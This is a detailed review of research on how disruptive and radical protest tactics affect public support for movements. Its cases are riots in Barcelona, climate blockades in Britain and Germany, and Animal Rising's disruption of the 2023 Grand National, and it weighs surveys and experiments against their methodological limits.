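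Radical tactics reduced support even among participants on the protesters' own side. Conservative participants became less supportive of anti-abortion activists after reading that they had blocked a clinic entrance. Liberals reacted similarly to anti-Trump protesters who had stopped carloads of Trump supporters from reaching a rally. Willer said in Stanford's *The Activist's Dilemma* (Nittle, 2021) that the team was "very surprised by how consistent these effects were". The anti-Trump protests also made participants more willing to support Trump, according to Rotman Insights Hub's *Extreme action costs popular support for protest movements*.

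These results make it unlikely that sympathy with a movement's goal reliably cancels the damage from radical tactics. They are weaker evidence against a modest reduction in that damage, because the experiments averaged fewer than 600 participants.

Nittle also describes a possible exception. Extreme protest is unlikely to change opinions on long-debated moral issues, such as abortion, even when it makes the activists less popular. If so, radical tactics could be less likely to backfire when the public is split into two entrenched camps than when 70% of people favour the goal without having thought much about it.

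Simpson and colleagues found no damage to the wider cause in either of their experiments. People who read about a violent climate group were no less supportive of climate policies than people who read about a peaceful one. In the animal rights experiment, people who read about a violent group were no less likely to say they would eat less meat. Everyone in these experiments also read about a separate peaceful group, which may have offset some of the damage. The questions also went beyond the groups' own demands, so the experiments could have missed an effect on support for those demands.

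Neither of these experiments found a significant difference between Republicans and Democrats in the radical flank effect, meaning how a violent first group affected support for the peaceful second one. Like the results in *The Activist's Dilemma*, this is evidence against the idea that prior views strongly change people's reactions, though party is only a rough proxy for sympathy with a movement's goal.

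### Rule-breaking without violence

In a 2021 paper, Shuman and colleagues tested the theory of constructive disruption in five studies across four settings, with 3,650 participants in total.

The first three studies compared nonviolent rule-breaking with law-abiding protest, violent protest and no protest. Only nonviolent rule-breaking produced the predicted shift among resistant people. In the third study, perceptions that the protest was both disruptive and constructive helped explain the result.

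The other two studies examined real protests. In one, people who saw an ongoing protest as constructively disruptive were more supportive of the disadvantaged group. The other followed participants in a continuing movement for two months. They show that the theory is relevant outside invented scenarios, but they are weaker evidence of cause and effect, because someone who comes to like a movement may start to describe its protests as constructive.

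These findings are hard to reconcile with *The Activist's Dilemma*. Blocking a highway counts as nonviolent rule-breaking in Shuman and colleagues' scheme, so it should raise support among resistant people. In Feinberg and colleagues' scheme it counts as extreme protest, which should lower support among nearly everyone.

The studies may disagree partly because they measured different outcomes. Feinberg and colleagues asked about support for a movement and its central cause, whereas Shuman and colleagues asked about concessions, which a person can accept to end a disruption. The protests also differed in whom they obstructed. Drivers heading for a Trump rally and women entering a clinic could not give the activists what they wanted, so obstructing them may have looked more like harm than pressure for a settlement. No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so this explanation remains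 a guess.

In a draft of the 2021 paper, Shuman (2020) cautioned against calling rule-breaking the most effective tactic, because law-abiding protest seemed better at mobilising sympathisers. The fracking experiment is consistent with this, since sympathisers were most willing to join groups that stayed peaceful. But the comparison was with a group that rioted, so the result is weak evidence of how sympathisers would respond to a blockade.

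*Revisiting constructive disruption* (2025), whose subtitle includes the phrase "the limits of support", extends the earlier research to issue-based movements. These movements are a demanding test because a bystander may not belong to any group that the protesters accuse of unfair advantage.

Shuman and colleagues questioned 1,004 people four times during Israel's 2023 protests against judicial reform, as the movement adopted roadblocks, strikes and "days of disruption". This let them group people by their initial views, which avoided the problem of measuring sympathy after the event. They found that weak opponents, but not strong ones, moved towards compromise.

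However, everyone in Israel lived through the disruptive protests, so there was no unexposed comparison group. The conflict over the reforms was developing at the same time, and sympathisers may have increased their participation because the stakes seemed higher.

### A riot in Barcelona

A real riot also brings police action, political statements and arguments about who started it, which invented news stories usually leave out. Muñoz and Anduiza (2019), in *'If a Fight Starts, Watch the Crowd'*, studied a riot that broke out while they were surveying 1,500 Barcelona residents in person. On 23 May 2016, police evicted squatters from a former bank in the Gràcia district. Protests against the eviction turned into several nights of rioting, with burning barricades, property damage and dozens of injuries.

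The squat had links to the 15M, or *indignados*, an anti-austerity movement that had been almost entirely nonviolent since it began in 2011. Among respondents with an opinion, 65% sympathised with the movement before the riots and 55% did afterwards. After adjusting for differences between the people interviewed before and after, Muñoz and Anduiza estimated a fall of 12 percentage points.

The researchers could not ask people surveyed after the riots how they had felt beforehand, so they used the vote people recalled casting in the 2015 general election. They classified voters for En Comú-Podem, a left-wing alliance close to the 15M, as core supporters. Voters for two centre-left parties counted as weak supporters, and voters for centre-right or right-wing parties as opposers. People who had not voted or had cast a blank ballot counted as non-aligned.

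| Group, by remembered vote | Sympathised before the riots | Sympathised after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core supporters | 91.9% | 90.2% | −1.7 |
| Weak supporters | 67.1% | 51.1% | −16.0 |
| Opposers | 40.6% | 27.4% | −13.2 |
| Non-aligned | 60.0% | 26.1% | −33.9 |

Adjusted estimates also show the smallest loss among core supporters, at about 7 points, compared with 15.5 among weak supporters and 13 among opposers. The figure for the non-aligned is unreliable because the survey included fewer than 100 of them.

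The evidence that core supporters reacted less is suggestive but not firm. The extra loss among weak supporters was only marginally significant (p < .10), and the extra loss among opposers was not significant. Both differences were significant when the researchers classified people by party identification. When they used left-right position instead, neither the centre-left nor the right differed significantly from the far left.

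Core supporters lost the least sympathy, which a floor effect cannot explain because they started with the most. Muñoz and Anduiza think core supporters were more likely than weak supporters to hear and believe the movement's version of events, which blamed the authorities. People who know a movement well can also distinguish a small group of rioters from everyone else in it more easily than weak supporters can.

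This may be why committed activists misjudge how others will react. Nittle describes a pilot survey by Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff in which 114 of 121 activists were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics. The activists believed that such tactics would increase popular support.

Four in ten of the people Muñoz and Anduiza classed as opposers, based on remembered votes, sympathised with the 15M before the riots. Opposers therefore still had considerable support to withdraw, though Muñoz and Anduiza had expected that they might have little. Remembered votes are also a rough measure of opposition, since so many people in this category did not oppose the movement.

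The fall in support cannot be attributed to violence alone. The researchers found no significant change when they compared only the three or four days on either side of the outbreak. Support fell over several days, after people had heard about the eviction, the police response and what politicians thought of it. However, opinions of unrelated movements did not fall in the same way, and the drop was far larger among residents of Gràcia, which makes it more likely that the episode caused the change.

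The 15M was a popular movement in a sympathetic city, but it still lost a lot of support. Muñoz and Anduiza suggest that its popularity may even have made the loss larger, because so many people had support to withdraw. Memories of terrorism by the Basque separatist group ETA may also have made Spaniards less tolerant of political violence than people elsewhere.

### Conflicts between the findings

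In Barcelona the most sympathetic people reacted least to violence, whereas in the fracking experiment sympathisers reacted most. The two studies used different questions. People in Barcelona were asked whether they sympathised with the 15M, yes or no. A strong supporter could become much less enthusiastic and still answer "yes", while a weak supporter needed only a small change of mind to switch to "no". A yes-or-no question can therefore make core supporters look steadier than they are, while a seven-point scale would show their loss of enthusiasm.

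Participants in the fracking experiment also rated the violent group itself, whereas the rioters in Gràcia were a small part of the 15M. The closer comparison for the 15M is therefore a peaceful main group with a violent flank. In the experiments by Dasch and colleagues and by Simpson and colleagues, support for such a group rose or stayed level, but support for the 15M fell by 12 points.

Experimenters give each group its own name and description, which makes the groups easy to tell apart. Muñoz and Anduiza argue that most citizens do not follow movements closely enough to tell groups apart, so violence by a few counts against the whole movement. Dasch and colleagues asked about the anti-fracking movement as a whole, and the tactics made no difference to the answers. But they suspect participants did not know what "the overall movement" meant, because the article had described only two separate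 groups.

Prior sympathy may also matter in a way that the usual interaction test cannot detect. In Barcelona, weak supporters lost more sympathy than core supporters. In Israel, weak opponents changed their views and strong ones did not. The tactics differed and the reactions were opposite, but in both cases people with weaker commitments changed their attitudes more.

The standard interaction test assumes that the effect of protest rises or falls in a straight line as sympathy increases. Suppose that a riot lowers support by 2 points among people in the middle of the sympathy scale but has no effect on people at either end. If participants are spread evenly across the scale, the estimated interaction will be zero. A researcher could conclude that prior views make no difference, even though they determine who reacts. To detect this pattern, the researcher would have to estimate the effect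 separately for strong and weak supporters and for strong and weak opponents, with enough people in each group to compare them.

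## Climate protest where most people want action

If a popular goal protects a movement from backlash against radical tactics, the effect should appear in climate protest. Most people in Britain and Germany are worried about climate change, and activists in both countries have spent years blocking roads over it. Researchers there have surveyed the public around the time of real campaigns and tested reactions to invented ones.

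### Support for the goal and for its price

Support for climate action shrinks when pollsters ask about particular measures. About four in five Britons call climate change an important issue. *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss* (Özden and Glover, 2022) reports a YouGov survey from March 2022, just before Just Stop Oil's first large campaign. On a seven-point scale, agreement that fossil fuels are major contributors to climate change averaged 5.13. Support for three measures in line with the group's goals, including an end to new oil and gas licences, averaged 4.61, not far above the midpoint. When YouGov asked in July 2023 whether the government was right to issue new licences, 42% said it was right, 27% said it was wrong and 31% did not know, according to Berglund and colleagues.

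Germans show a similar gap. Table.Media's *Climate in Numbers* (2024) describes a survey by More in Common, an organisation that studies social cohesion. Concern about the climate remained high, but more than a third of respondents expected environmental measures to make their lives worse, and only about a fifth expected them to make their lives better. Many wanted climate policy to be "affordable". The German report *Wer unterstützt Klimaschutz* cites the view that Germans argue more about how to protect the climate than about whether to do it.

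Climate activists gain little popularity from campaigning for a popular cause. In April 2022, 18% of Britons supported Just Stop Oil's protests and 56% opposed them. *Mona Lisa is not smiling anymore* (Mannoni, 2026) cites an Italian poll from February 2024 in which 22% supported climate activists, while 77% supported the farmers who were blocking roads at the time. Italians evidently do not object to all roadblocks. One possible reason for the difference is that the climate campaign had gone on for much longer.

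### The M25 blockades

From 7 to 11 November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists climbed gantries above the M25 and brought traffic to a halt. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance and had YouGov survey 1,741 people on 4 November, then 1,415 of them again between 14 and 21 November. Because the same people answered twice, the researchers could check whether people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also changed their views more than others.

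| Average score | Before | After | Change that went with one extra point of awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification with Friends of the Earth | 3.98 | 4.06 | +0.14 (p = .004) |
| Support for Friends of the Earth | 4.35 | 4.41 | +0.09 (p = .007) |
| Support for climate policies | 4.28 | 4.49 | −0.05 (p = .19) |

People who had learned more about the radical group tended to warm to the moderate one. Their support for climate policies did not increase and may have fallen slightly, though that association was not statistically significant.

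The effects are small even if the blockades caused them. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points. Multiplying this by 0.09 gives a gain of about 0.02 points in support for Friends of the Earth, roughly a third of the measured rise. Support for climate policies rose by 0.21 points over the fortnight, but the same calculation gives a loss of 0.01 points, so something other than awareness of Just Stop Oil must have produced that rise.

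The researchers attribute the rise in policy support largely to COP27, the United Nations climate conference, which ran from 6 to 18 November. They accept that the conference may also have raised support for Friends of the Earth. Their before-and-after survey could not separate the effects of the conference from those of the blockades, because nearly everyone in Britain could have seen news of both and there was no unexposed group for comparison.

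The researchers' case for a radical flank effect therefore rests on differences between individuals. People who learned more about Just Stop Oil warmed more to Friends of the Earth, which the conference could not explain if it had moved everyone equally. But some people probably followed the news more closely that fortnight, and they would have heard more about the blockades, the conference and environmental groups. One might expect such people to become keener on climate policies too. They did not, which supports the researchers' case. The survey may also have created some of the contrast by asking about the two groups one after the other.

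Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) is less careful. It presents a rise from 50.4% to 53.7%, or about 2 million people, as growth in support for Friends of the Earth and evidence of a radical flank effect. Those figures measured support for the organisation's goals. Support for the organisation itself rose less, from 50.3% to 52.9%, and neither increase isolates the effect of the blockades from that of COP27. The fund pays for disruptive campaigns, so it has an interest in reporting the larger increase.

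Social Change Lab also found some sign of the pattern that the common view predicts. People who knew more about Just Stop Oil supported climate policies more if they identified strongly with Friends of the Earth, and less if they identified with it weakly. This interaction was highly significant (p < .001), but it compares different people rather than the same people over time. Those who follow politics closely may simply know more about protest groups and hold firmer opinions on either side. When the researchers compared changes in awareness with changes in policy support, the pattern was in the same direction but not significant (p = .14). The blockades may have polarised opinion a little, but the survey cannot establish that they did.

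Social Change Lab's earlier surveys, around Just Stop Oil's campaign of April 2022, showed no sign of backfire either. Özden and Glover compared three separate samples of about 2,000 people. Average support for the group's goals went from 4.61 to 4.67, well within the margin of error. The share willing to take part in some form of climate activism rose from 8.7% to 11.3%, but the change in average willingness was only marginally significant (p = .09). Awareness of the motorway blockades had seemed to go with lower policy support, but awareness of these protests did not. Social Change Lab speculates that this is because they mainly targeted oil depots.

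### One hundred news articles

In a randomised trial, chance decides who reads about a protest, so an event such as COP27 affects both groups alike. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* gives preliminary results from a trial that used real British news coverage. The researchers gathered every mainstream article about a disruptive environmental protest in the two years to October 2025 and picked 100 at random, with widely read articles more likely to be chosen. They showed each article to about 26 people and compared these 2,573 readers with 649 people who had read nothing. Most experiments use a single story, and their results may depend on its details, so this trial comes closer to measuring the effect of the coverage as a whole.

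According to Vandeweerdt, reading an article increased the share of people who named the environment as one of the country's top problems "by 13%", from a baseline of 13%. Support for three policies, including a phase-out of new petrol and diesel vehicles by 2035, increased by 3%. The share who agreed with "I see myself as an environmentalist" fell by 5%. Each change could be relative to the baseline or in percentage points, so the share naming the environment could have risen to about 15% or to 26%.

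| Outcome | Without an article | With an article, if the change is a proportion | With an article, if the change is in points | Rough margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the environment as a top problem | 13% | 14.7% | 26% | 3 points |
| Supports the policies | 47% | 48.4% | 50% | 4.3 points |
| Sees self as an environmentalist | 54% | 51.3% | 49% | 4.3 points |

The last column is a simple calculation from the sizes of the two groups. Vandeweerdt describes all three changes as outside the margin of error. For salience and identity, that can only be true if the figures are percentage points. In that case, one article doubled the share of people who named the environment, from about one in eight to one in four. The 3-point gain in policy support is the least secure of the three results because it falls inside the rough margin. It presumably depends on a more sensitive analysis,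 such as one that uses people's average scores instead of counting supporters.

The gain in salience is large, but people answered just after reading about environmental protest. Nobody knows how much of the gain lasts, or whether the effects of many articles add up. The fall in environmentalist identity may also be less serious than it looks. Someone who has just read about activists stopping traffic may reject the label because they now associate it with those activists, while still caring just as much about the environment. The trial found no measurable change in concern about climate change or in what people intended to do about it.

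Vandeweerdt leans towards judging the protests beneficial, because policy support matters more directly than an identity label. In a straw poll of twelve research colleagues, six thought the policy result mattered more, one chose the identity result and five thought the question too uncertain to call.

Support may have risen because the policies in the trial were not necessarily the ones that the protesters in the articles were demanding. In an earlier study, Vandeweerdt asked about the activists' own demands and found a small backlash. The University of Copenhagen's *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (2025) describes that study's two experiments, one on a Danish motorway blockade and the other on an interrupted snooker match in Britain. People who read about the protests were more likely to name climate change as a major issue, and their general concern did not change. But the Danish activists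 had blocked the road to stop new motorways from being built, and people who read about them became more favourable to new motorways. A disruptive protest can apparently draw attention to a popular cause and still reduce support for the protesters' specific demand.

Reactions to a protest can also depend on the news source. In April 2019, Extinction Rebellion blocked five central London junctions for about ten days. Kenward and Brick (2024), in *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom*, followed 832 people before, during and after the protest, and ran an experiment with another 1,441. Among the 832, environmental concern rose without becoming more polarised. In the experiment, a BBC report and a video by the activists increased support for environmental activism, while an article from the *Daily Mail*, a right-leaning newspaper, reduced it.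 Outside an experiment, people choose their own news, so opponents of a movement may react badly partly because they read hostile accounts of it. Kenward had taken part in the protest and Extinction Rebellion commissioned the data collection, but the researchers published their analysis plan before running most of the analyses.

### Blockades, spray paint and soup

A march and a blockade usually differ in size, place and legality as well as in disruption. Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk*, tried to isolate the effect of obstruction. In June 2023, they had 1,698 people in Germany each read one of three reports about an unannounced climate protest beside the transport ministry in Berlin. The activists stood in a park in one version and blocked the street next to it in another. In the third, they blocked the street and angry bystanders used force against them.

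On a scale from 1 to 11, approval of the activists' actions averaged 8.0 for the protest in the park, 5.9 for the blockade and 5.6 for the blockade with violence against the protesters. But support for their demands was about the same in all three groups. The groups also didn't differ much in their feelings towards Fridays for Future (the school strike movement) or Last Generation (the group behind most of Germany's road blockades), or in their willingness to vote for each major party. The researchers had expected the bystanders' violence to win the activists some sympathy, but it made no significant difference.

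This is good evidence that people can dislike a tactic without turning against the demand, but weaker evidence that prior sympathy is the reason, because Joly and colleagues found much the same pattern among Green voters, centre-right and right-wing voters, and regular drivers. Contrary to the common view, the one exception was among Green voters, the activists' natural allies. They approved of the actions less when they read about bystanders turning violent than when they read about the blockade alone, though their support for the demands did not change.

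The researchers recruited volunteers through social media and an email list. Two-thirds were men, and on average they were to the left of the German public. They had already heard a great deal about blockades. Of those who read about the protest in the park, 23% later said the activists had blocked a street. One more news report could hardly have changed their opinion of the movement.

Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* describes two experiments by Nylund and colleagues, one with 178 Australian psychology students and the other with 511 people in Britain. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or a protest in which activists blockaded a building and defaced it with spray paint. Both samples judged the more extreme activists less moral, identified with them less and supported them less. The researchers questioned the British participants in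 more detail, and those who read about the blockade also became more concerned about climate change and more willing to act on it than those who read about the rally. Reactions were the same whether the activists targeted a fossil fuel company's headquarters or a shop.

Attacks on famous paintings might seem more likely to backfire, because paintings have nothing to do with fossil fuels. Mannoni counted 60 climate protests targeting artworks between May 2022 and August 2024, and Italy was among the most affected countries. Activists generally used washable paint or aimed at protective glass, so they rarely damaged anything. In 2024 Mannoni surveyed 1,004 Italians and showed some of them a real news report about activists throwing soup at the glass over the *Mona Lisa*. The report described this as vandalism, as Italian newspapers usually did.

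More than four in five readers disapproved of the tactic, but they were no less worried about climate change, and no less inclined to vote for a green party, than people who had not seen the report. Mannoni also gave participants a one-euro bonus to keep or donate to an environmental organisation. The report made no significant difference to this choice either, and left-wing and right-wing participants did not differ significantly in their reactions.

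Readers who endorsed the tactic, or were unsure about it, were more worried about climate change and readier to join a protest than people who had seen no report. Mannoni suggests that the protest may have mobilised sympathisers. However, only the readers were asked about the tactic, and Mannoni compared this group, fewer than one in five of them, with everyone who had seen no report. People who did not object to throwing soup at the *Mona Lisa* were probably keener on climate action to begin with, so the report may not have changed them.

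Mannoni's sample was large enough to detect shifts of around 10%, but it could easily have missed a fall of two or three points. The largest experiment, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* (2025), did find losses. Fuller and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens, eight times as many people as Mannoni, and tested reactions to a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport and damage to infrastructure. The extreme actions reduced support for the group, willingness to join the climate movement and support for climate policies, such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. These losses grew as the actions became more extreme. The researchers found no sign that these actions helped a moderate climate group, whereas Simpson and colleagues had found such a benefit in the United States.

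The French result is the strongest experimental evidence that radical tactics can reduce support for a popular climate goal. It does not necessarily contradict the smaller studies, which may have been too small to detect a modest loss. It is harder to reconcile with Nylund's British experiment, in which concern and willingness to act increased. Nylund compared extreme protest with a peaceful rally, whereas the French researchers used a separate control condition. The French researchers also asked about policies, and people can worry more about the climate while becoming less willing to support a tax that activists want.

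None of these experiments shows clearly that sympathisers and opponents react differently to climate protest. An American experiment by Dylan Bugden, which Joly and colleagues summarise, comes closer. Peaceful protest and civil disobedience both raised support for the climate movement, but only among Democrats and independents who accepted that humans cause climate change, as the common view predicts about individuals. The other participants did not become more supportive of the movement, but this does not mean they turned against its goal.

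### Germany's loss of support for the movement

Germany is the hardest case for the idea that a popular cause can use radical tactics without losing support. More in Common found that support for the climate movement among Germans fell from 68% in 2021 to 34% in May 2023, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Support for climate movement halves as Germans reject street blockades*. Over the same period, the share who thought that climate protests often went too far rose from about half to 85%. Only 8% expressed sympathy for Last Generation's road blockades. The movement lost support in every part of society, not only among people who had always been doubtful.

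Young people, who had made up most of the school strikers, also became more critical. In the youth survey *Kurzfassung zentrale Ergebnisse Zukunft Jugend fragen 2023* (2024), 64% agreed that climate activists mainly spread exaggerated panic, up from 34% two years earlier. Seven in ten thought climate campaigners wanted to tell them how to live.

Last Generation began its disruptive protests in January 2022, between the two More in Common surveys, but other things changed too. Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up energy prices, and in the spring of 2023 Germans were arguing bitterly about a law to phase out new oil and gas heating. Someone who feared the cost of a new boiler might well have said that climate campaigners wanted to tell people how to live, even if no protest had ever blocked their way.

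The phrase "climate movement" had probably also changed its meaning. In 2021 it would have brought to mind school strikers, and by 2023 also people who glued themselves to roads. Someone who approved of the strikers throughout could still have answered the question differently in 2023, so the halving of support may overstate how much support moderate groups lost.

Logan's *Majority of Germans condemn the protest methods of climate activists* reports a poll in which 81% condemned the activists' methods and 86% said that Last Generation was damaging the public perception of the climate movement. Like the British poll on whether blockades hinder the cause, the second figure measures what people believe about others, but in Germany later surveys were consistent with that belief.

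In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) looked for an effect of radical protests on moderates in 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. They used a language model to classify how favourable each text was to Fridays for Future, after checking its classifications against those of human readers. Nearly all the comments they used for this came from two newspapers, the left-leaning *Die Zeit* and the right-leaning *Die Welt*.

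In the short term, readers' reactions split along political lines. For every ten additional articles about Last Generation in the previous 30 days, the odds of a more favourable comment about Fridays for Future rose by 7% at *Die Zeit* and fell by 5% at *Die Welt*. The same increase in articles about Fridays for Future itself was associated with a 10% fall in those odds at *Die Zeit* and a 4% rise at *Die Welt*. Relative to coverage of the moderates, coverage of the radicals was associated with more favourable comments about Fridays for Future from sympathetic readers and less favourable ones from unsympathetic readers.

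The advantage at *Die Zeit* did not last. Over the whole period, the odds of a favourable comment there rose by 14% for every 100 articles about Fridays for Future, but by only 7% for every 100 about Last Generation. Mayrhofer and colleagues suggest that prolonged attention to a radical group can erode the benefit moderates first gain from the contrast. People who comment on newspaper websites are an unusually engaged minority, and other events may also have influenced them. Still, a slow loss among sympathisers could help reconcile the More in Common surveys with Joly's experiment. A single report about a blockade had no effect on Fridays for Future in June 2023, but by then Germans had been hearing about blockades for well over a year.

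Support for climate action did not collapse along with support for the movement. Concern about the climate was still high a year after the May 2023 survey. The University of Hamburg's *Tabelle 9 Klimabewegung* also describes continuing general approval of climate measures, but a more critical mood towards the movement.

### What majority support protected

Support for the general goal of climate action has held up well despite disruptive protest. The British, German, Danish and Italian studies found no fall in concern about climate change, and two British studies found a rise. Support for the movement has fared much worse. In Germany it halved while the goal stayed popular. In Britain, only 29% of people surveyed by Berglund and colleagues in 2023 chose prison as the right punishment for non-violent disruption such as blocking a road. Yet a majority welcomed the harsh sentences that Just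 Stop Oil activists received in 2024, even though most people shared the activists' concern about the climate.

Specific demands fall somewhere in between. The Danish and French experiments found some backfire, Joly and colleagues found none, and the M25 survey was inconclusive. In Britain, Just Stop Oil may have done little harm to its demand partly because few people knew what the demand was, and so did not connect it with the protests. When Berglund and colleagues asked 250 people in July 2023, 83% had heard of the group, but only 17 people could describe its demand reasonably accurately. Many of the others thought it wanted to stop all use of fossil fuels at once. Newspapers had largely stopped explaining the demand. Even in the left-leaning *Guardian*, 19 of the 27 articles that mentioned the group in April 2022 stated the demand clearly, compared with 2 of 34 in June 2023.

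It is also uncertain whether majority support protected the general goal. Mannoni suggests that climate change has become so politicised in Italy that people's opinions about it have hardened. If so, a protest would be just as unlikely to reduce support for an unpopular cause on which opinions were equally settled. The climate studies cannot separate the effect of popularity from that of firm opinions, because the general goal is both popular and familiar. Separating them would require studying a cause whose demands most people reject or have barely considered.

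## Animal rights protest and a less popular demand

Animal rights protest shows how the public reacts to a cause with less support than climate action. Support depends on what activists demand. Most people in Britain want farmers to treat animals better, but far fewer would end animal farming altogether. Many people also know little about modern farming, so their opinions on it may be less settled than those on climate change.

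### Support for welfare and for abolition

In June 2026, 87% of UK adults said it was important to protect the welfare of farmed animals, according to Opinium's *Public attitudes to farm animal welfare* (2026). The Conservative Animal Welfare Foundation, which commissioned the poll, gives more details in *Farm Animal Welfare in British Public Opinion* (2026). More than half of respondents had never heard of farrowing crates, which confine sows around the time they give birth. After reading a factual description, 51% wanted to ban the crates, 25% would permit some use and 24% were unsure.

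Social Change Lab's *Knowledge and attitudes to factory farming practices in the UK and US* found that even a ban on factory farming had more supporters (56%) than opponents (22%) among UK respondents. Yet only 1% of respondents named factory farming among the three most important issues facing their country. Support shrinks when a measure would cost people money. Bhattacharya, Bryant and Couture (2023) found that 57% of people in the UK thought most people should eat less meat, but 69% opposed a meat tax.

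Simple polls suggest that many people would go much further. In a 2017 American survey by the Sentience Institute, 43% supported a ban on slaughterhouses and 30% a ban on all animal farming. But 97% agreed that eating meat is a personal choice, which either ban would largely take away. When other researchers repeated the slaughterhouse question, 27% of those who agreed with a ban said they hadn't realized it would mean they could not eat meat.

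Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* reports a stricter test from 2022. The think tank gave 2,698 Americans a definition of a slaughterhouse and an argument on each side, and asked them to explain their answers. Only 15.7% supported a ban and 67.7% opposed it. The wording may have lowered support, because the argument against a ban included the claim that current practices are humane. Still, the gap between 43% and 16% suggests that much of the support in simple polls disappears once people consider what a ban would mean.

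| Demand | Country | Support | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory welfare labels | UK | 76% | Opinium |
| Stronger farm animal welfare laws | UK | 70% | Opinium |
| Ban on cages | UK | 57% | Conservative Animal Welfare Foundation |
| Ban on factory farming | UK | 56% | Social Change Lab |
| Ban on factory farming | US | 45% | Social Change Lab |
| Ban on slaughterhouses, after arguments on both sides | US | 16% | Rethink Priorities |

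British support for abolition could be higher than American support, as it is for a ban on factory farming. But it is unlikely to be near a majority, since 71% of people in Britain think it acceptable to hunt animals for food, according to YouGov.

### The 2023 Grand National

The Grand National at Aintree is Britain's biggest horse race. On 15 April 2023, activists from Animal Rising, a group that opposes the exploitation of animals for food and entertainment, got onto the course and delayed the start by 14 minutes. Police made 118 arrests, some of them over a blockade of the M57 motorway, according to the BBC's *Grand National*. A horse named Hill Sixteen died after falling during the race.

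*Short and Long-Term Effects of Disruptive Animal Rights Protest* (Ostarek, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports three waves of surveys on the public's reaction. Faunalytics' summary for animal advocates, *Effects Of A Disruptive Animal Rights Protest*, reports that 1,997 people took part before the race and 1,720 just after it. The third wave, six months later, had 1,356 respondents, according to Faunalytics' *The Long-Term Impact Of A Disruptive Animal Rights Protest*.

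The researchers asked how strongly people agreed that society has a broken relationship with animals and needs to change how it treats animals used for entertainment and food. They also asked whether using animals for entertainment is moral, how people felt about vegans, and how much they had thought about animal welfare in the past week. Animal Rising had told the researchers which opinions it hoped to influence. As in Social Change Lab's M25 survey, the main test was whether people who became more aware of the group or its protest also changed their views more.

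Rogers, Özden and colleagues reported immediate results that look like backfire in the strict sense. People who had heard more about the protest had thought more about animal welfare, but had become less likely to agree that society's relationship with animals is broken or that it should treat animals differently. Their attitudes to vegans had also worsened.

Social Change Lab's *Animal Rising's Grand National Protest* is inconsistent about whether awareness went with greater acceptance of using animals for entertainment. The text says that it did, but the caption to the main results says that it did not. The two statements may refer to different measures, because the researchers asked separately about awareness of Animal Rising and awareness of the protest. For some other questions, the report found no statistically significant effect.

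Like the M25 survey, the study had no unexposed comparison group, and people who heard a lot about the protest may have differed from those who heard little. Racing fans, for example, would have been more likely to see the delayed start and to resent it. Comparing each person's answers before and after the race removes the effect of lasting differences in opinion, but racing fans' reactions may still not be typical of the public's.

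### Polarisation after the race

Rogers and colleagues found the harm only among people whose views were already quite unfavourable to animals, while people with very favourable views moved towards Animal Rising's position. The common view predicts this pattern for individuals. The overall effect was negative because the unfavourable group was much larger.

Few people held very favourable views, even though 87% of the country calls farm animal welfare important, probably because the survey asked about more demanding ideas. Someone who buys free-range eggs and enjoys a day at the races cares about welfare, but may not think that society's relationship with animals is broken. This person is a sympathiser on welfare but a resistant observer on Animal Rising's goals.

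The split is weaker evidence than the overall result because it came from an exploratory analysis that the researchers had not committed to in advance. Sympathisers and opponents may also have seen different coverage. People who had heard about the protest from *The Guardian*, social media or friends and family supported Animal Rising more than those who had heard about it from the BBC, while those who had heard from ITV supported it less than the BBC group. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for politics, demographics and attitudes to animals. But people choose their news for reasons that such adjustments can miss, so the survey cannot show how much the coverage changed their minds.

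### Six months later

By the third wave, people who knew more about the protest no longer had noticeably worse attitudes to animals than people who knew less. The smaller sample is unlikely to explain this, because it would have widened the margins of error by only about 13% compared with the second wave. People may have forgotten how much they had heard, which would weaken any link between awareness and attitudes. Still, the result is evidence against a large and lasting backlash.

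The gain in salience had faded as well. People were thinking about animal welfare about as often as they had before the race.

Meanwhile, attitudes to animals had improved overall. The researchers compared a representative sample from before the race with a separate sample questioned six months later. In *Short and long-term effects of disruptive animal rights protest*, Social Change Lab suggests that the public may have got over its anger and absorbed the activists' message, but warns that unrelated factors could also explain the improvement.

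The evidence gives little reason to credit the protest with improving attitudes. Attitudes improved whether or not people knew about it, according to *The impact of protest*, an article in The Ecologist based on a Social Change Lab press release. If the protest had changed minds directly, attitudes should have improved most among those who had heard most about it. It might have worked indirectly, for instance by starting conversations that reached people who had never heard of Animal Rising, but other campaigns, news about farming or an existing trend could also explain the improvement.

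Ostarek and colleagues suggest that the initial backlash "might be a necessary short-term setback" on the way to more progressive attitudes. Their data fit another explanation equally well, in which the protest annoyed people for a while, had no lasting effect, and coincided with an improvement that would have happened anyway.

In May 2023, a month after the race, an annual YouGov poll for the charity World Horse Welfare found that about 40% of the public would support using horses in sport only if their welfare improved, and 20% would not support it at all. Both figures were about the same as in 2022, according to Horse & Hound's *The horse world must be brave and proactive* (2023). The protest evidently did not shift opinion on horse sport much in either direction, though the poll did not cover farming.

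By 2026, the share who rejected horse sport outright had risen to 24.4%, from 19.5% in 2022. Horse & Hound's *‘We don’t have much humility’ but we can all learn* (2026) reports that the charity's chief executive said the rise might be within the margin of error. Even if the rise is real, it happened over four years and could have many causes.

### Coverage, sign-ups and donations

The protest was much more successful at attracting attention and recruits. On the day of the race, more than 400 media articles mentioned Animal Rising, and its representatives were invited to more than 60 interviews. Direct donations rose sharply in the following days, to their highest level of the year so far, except for one day in February.

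Sign-ups to take action with Animal Rising shot up when a journalist leaked the group's plans, and peaked again in the days before the race. Much of this recruitment therefore came from people responding to the prospect of disruption, before anyone had delayed a race. These are the group's own figures and do not show how many recruits stayed, but the timing makes it likely that the campaign prompted the surge.

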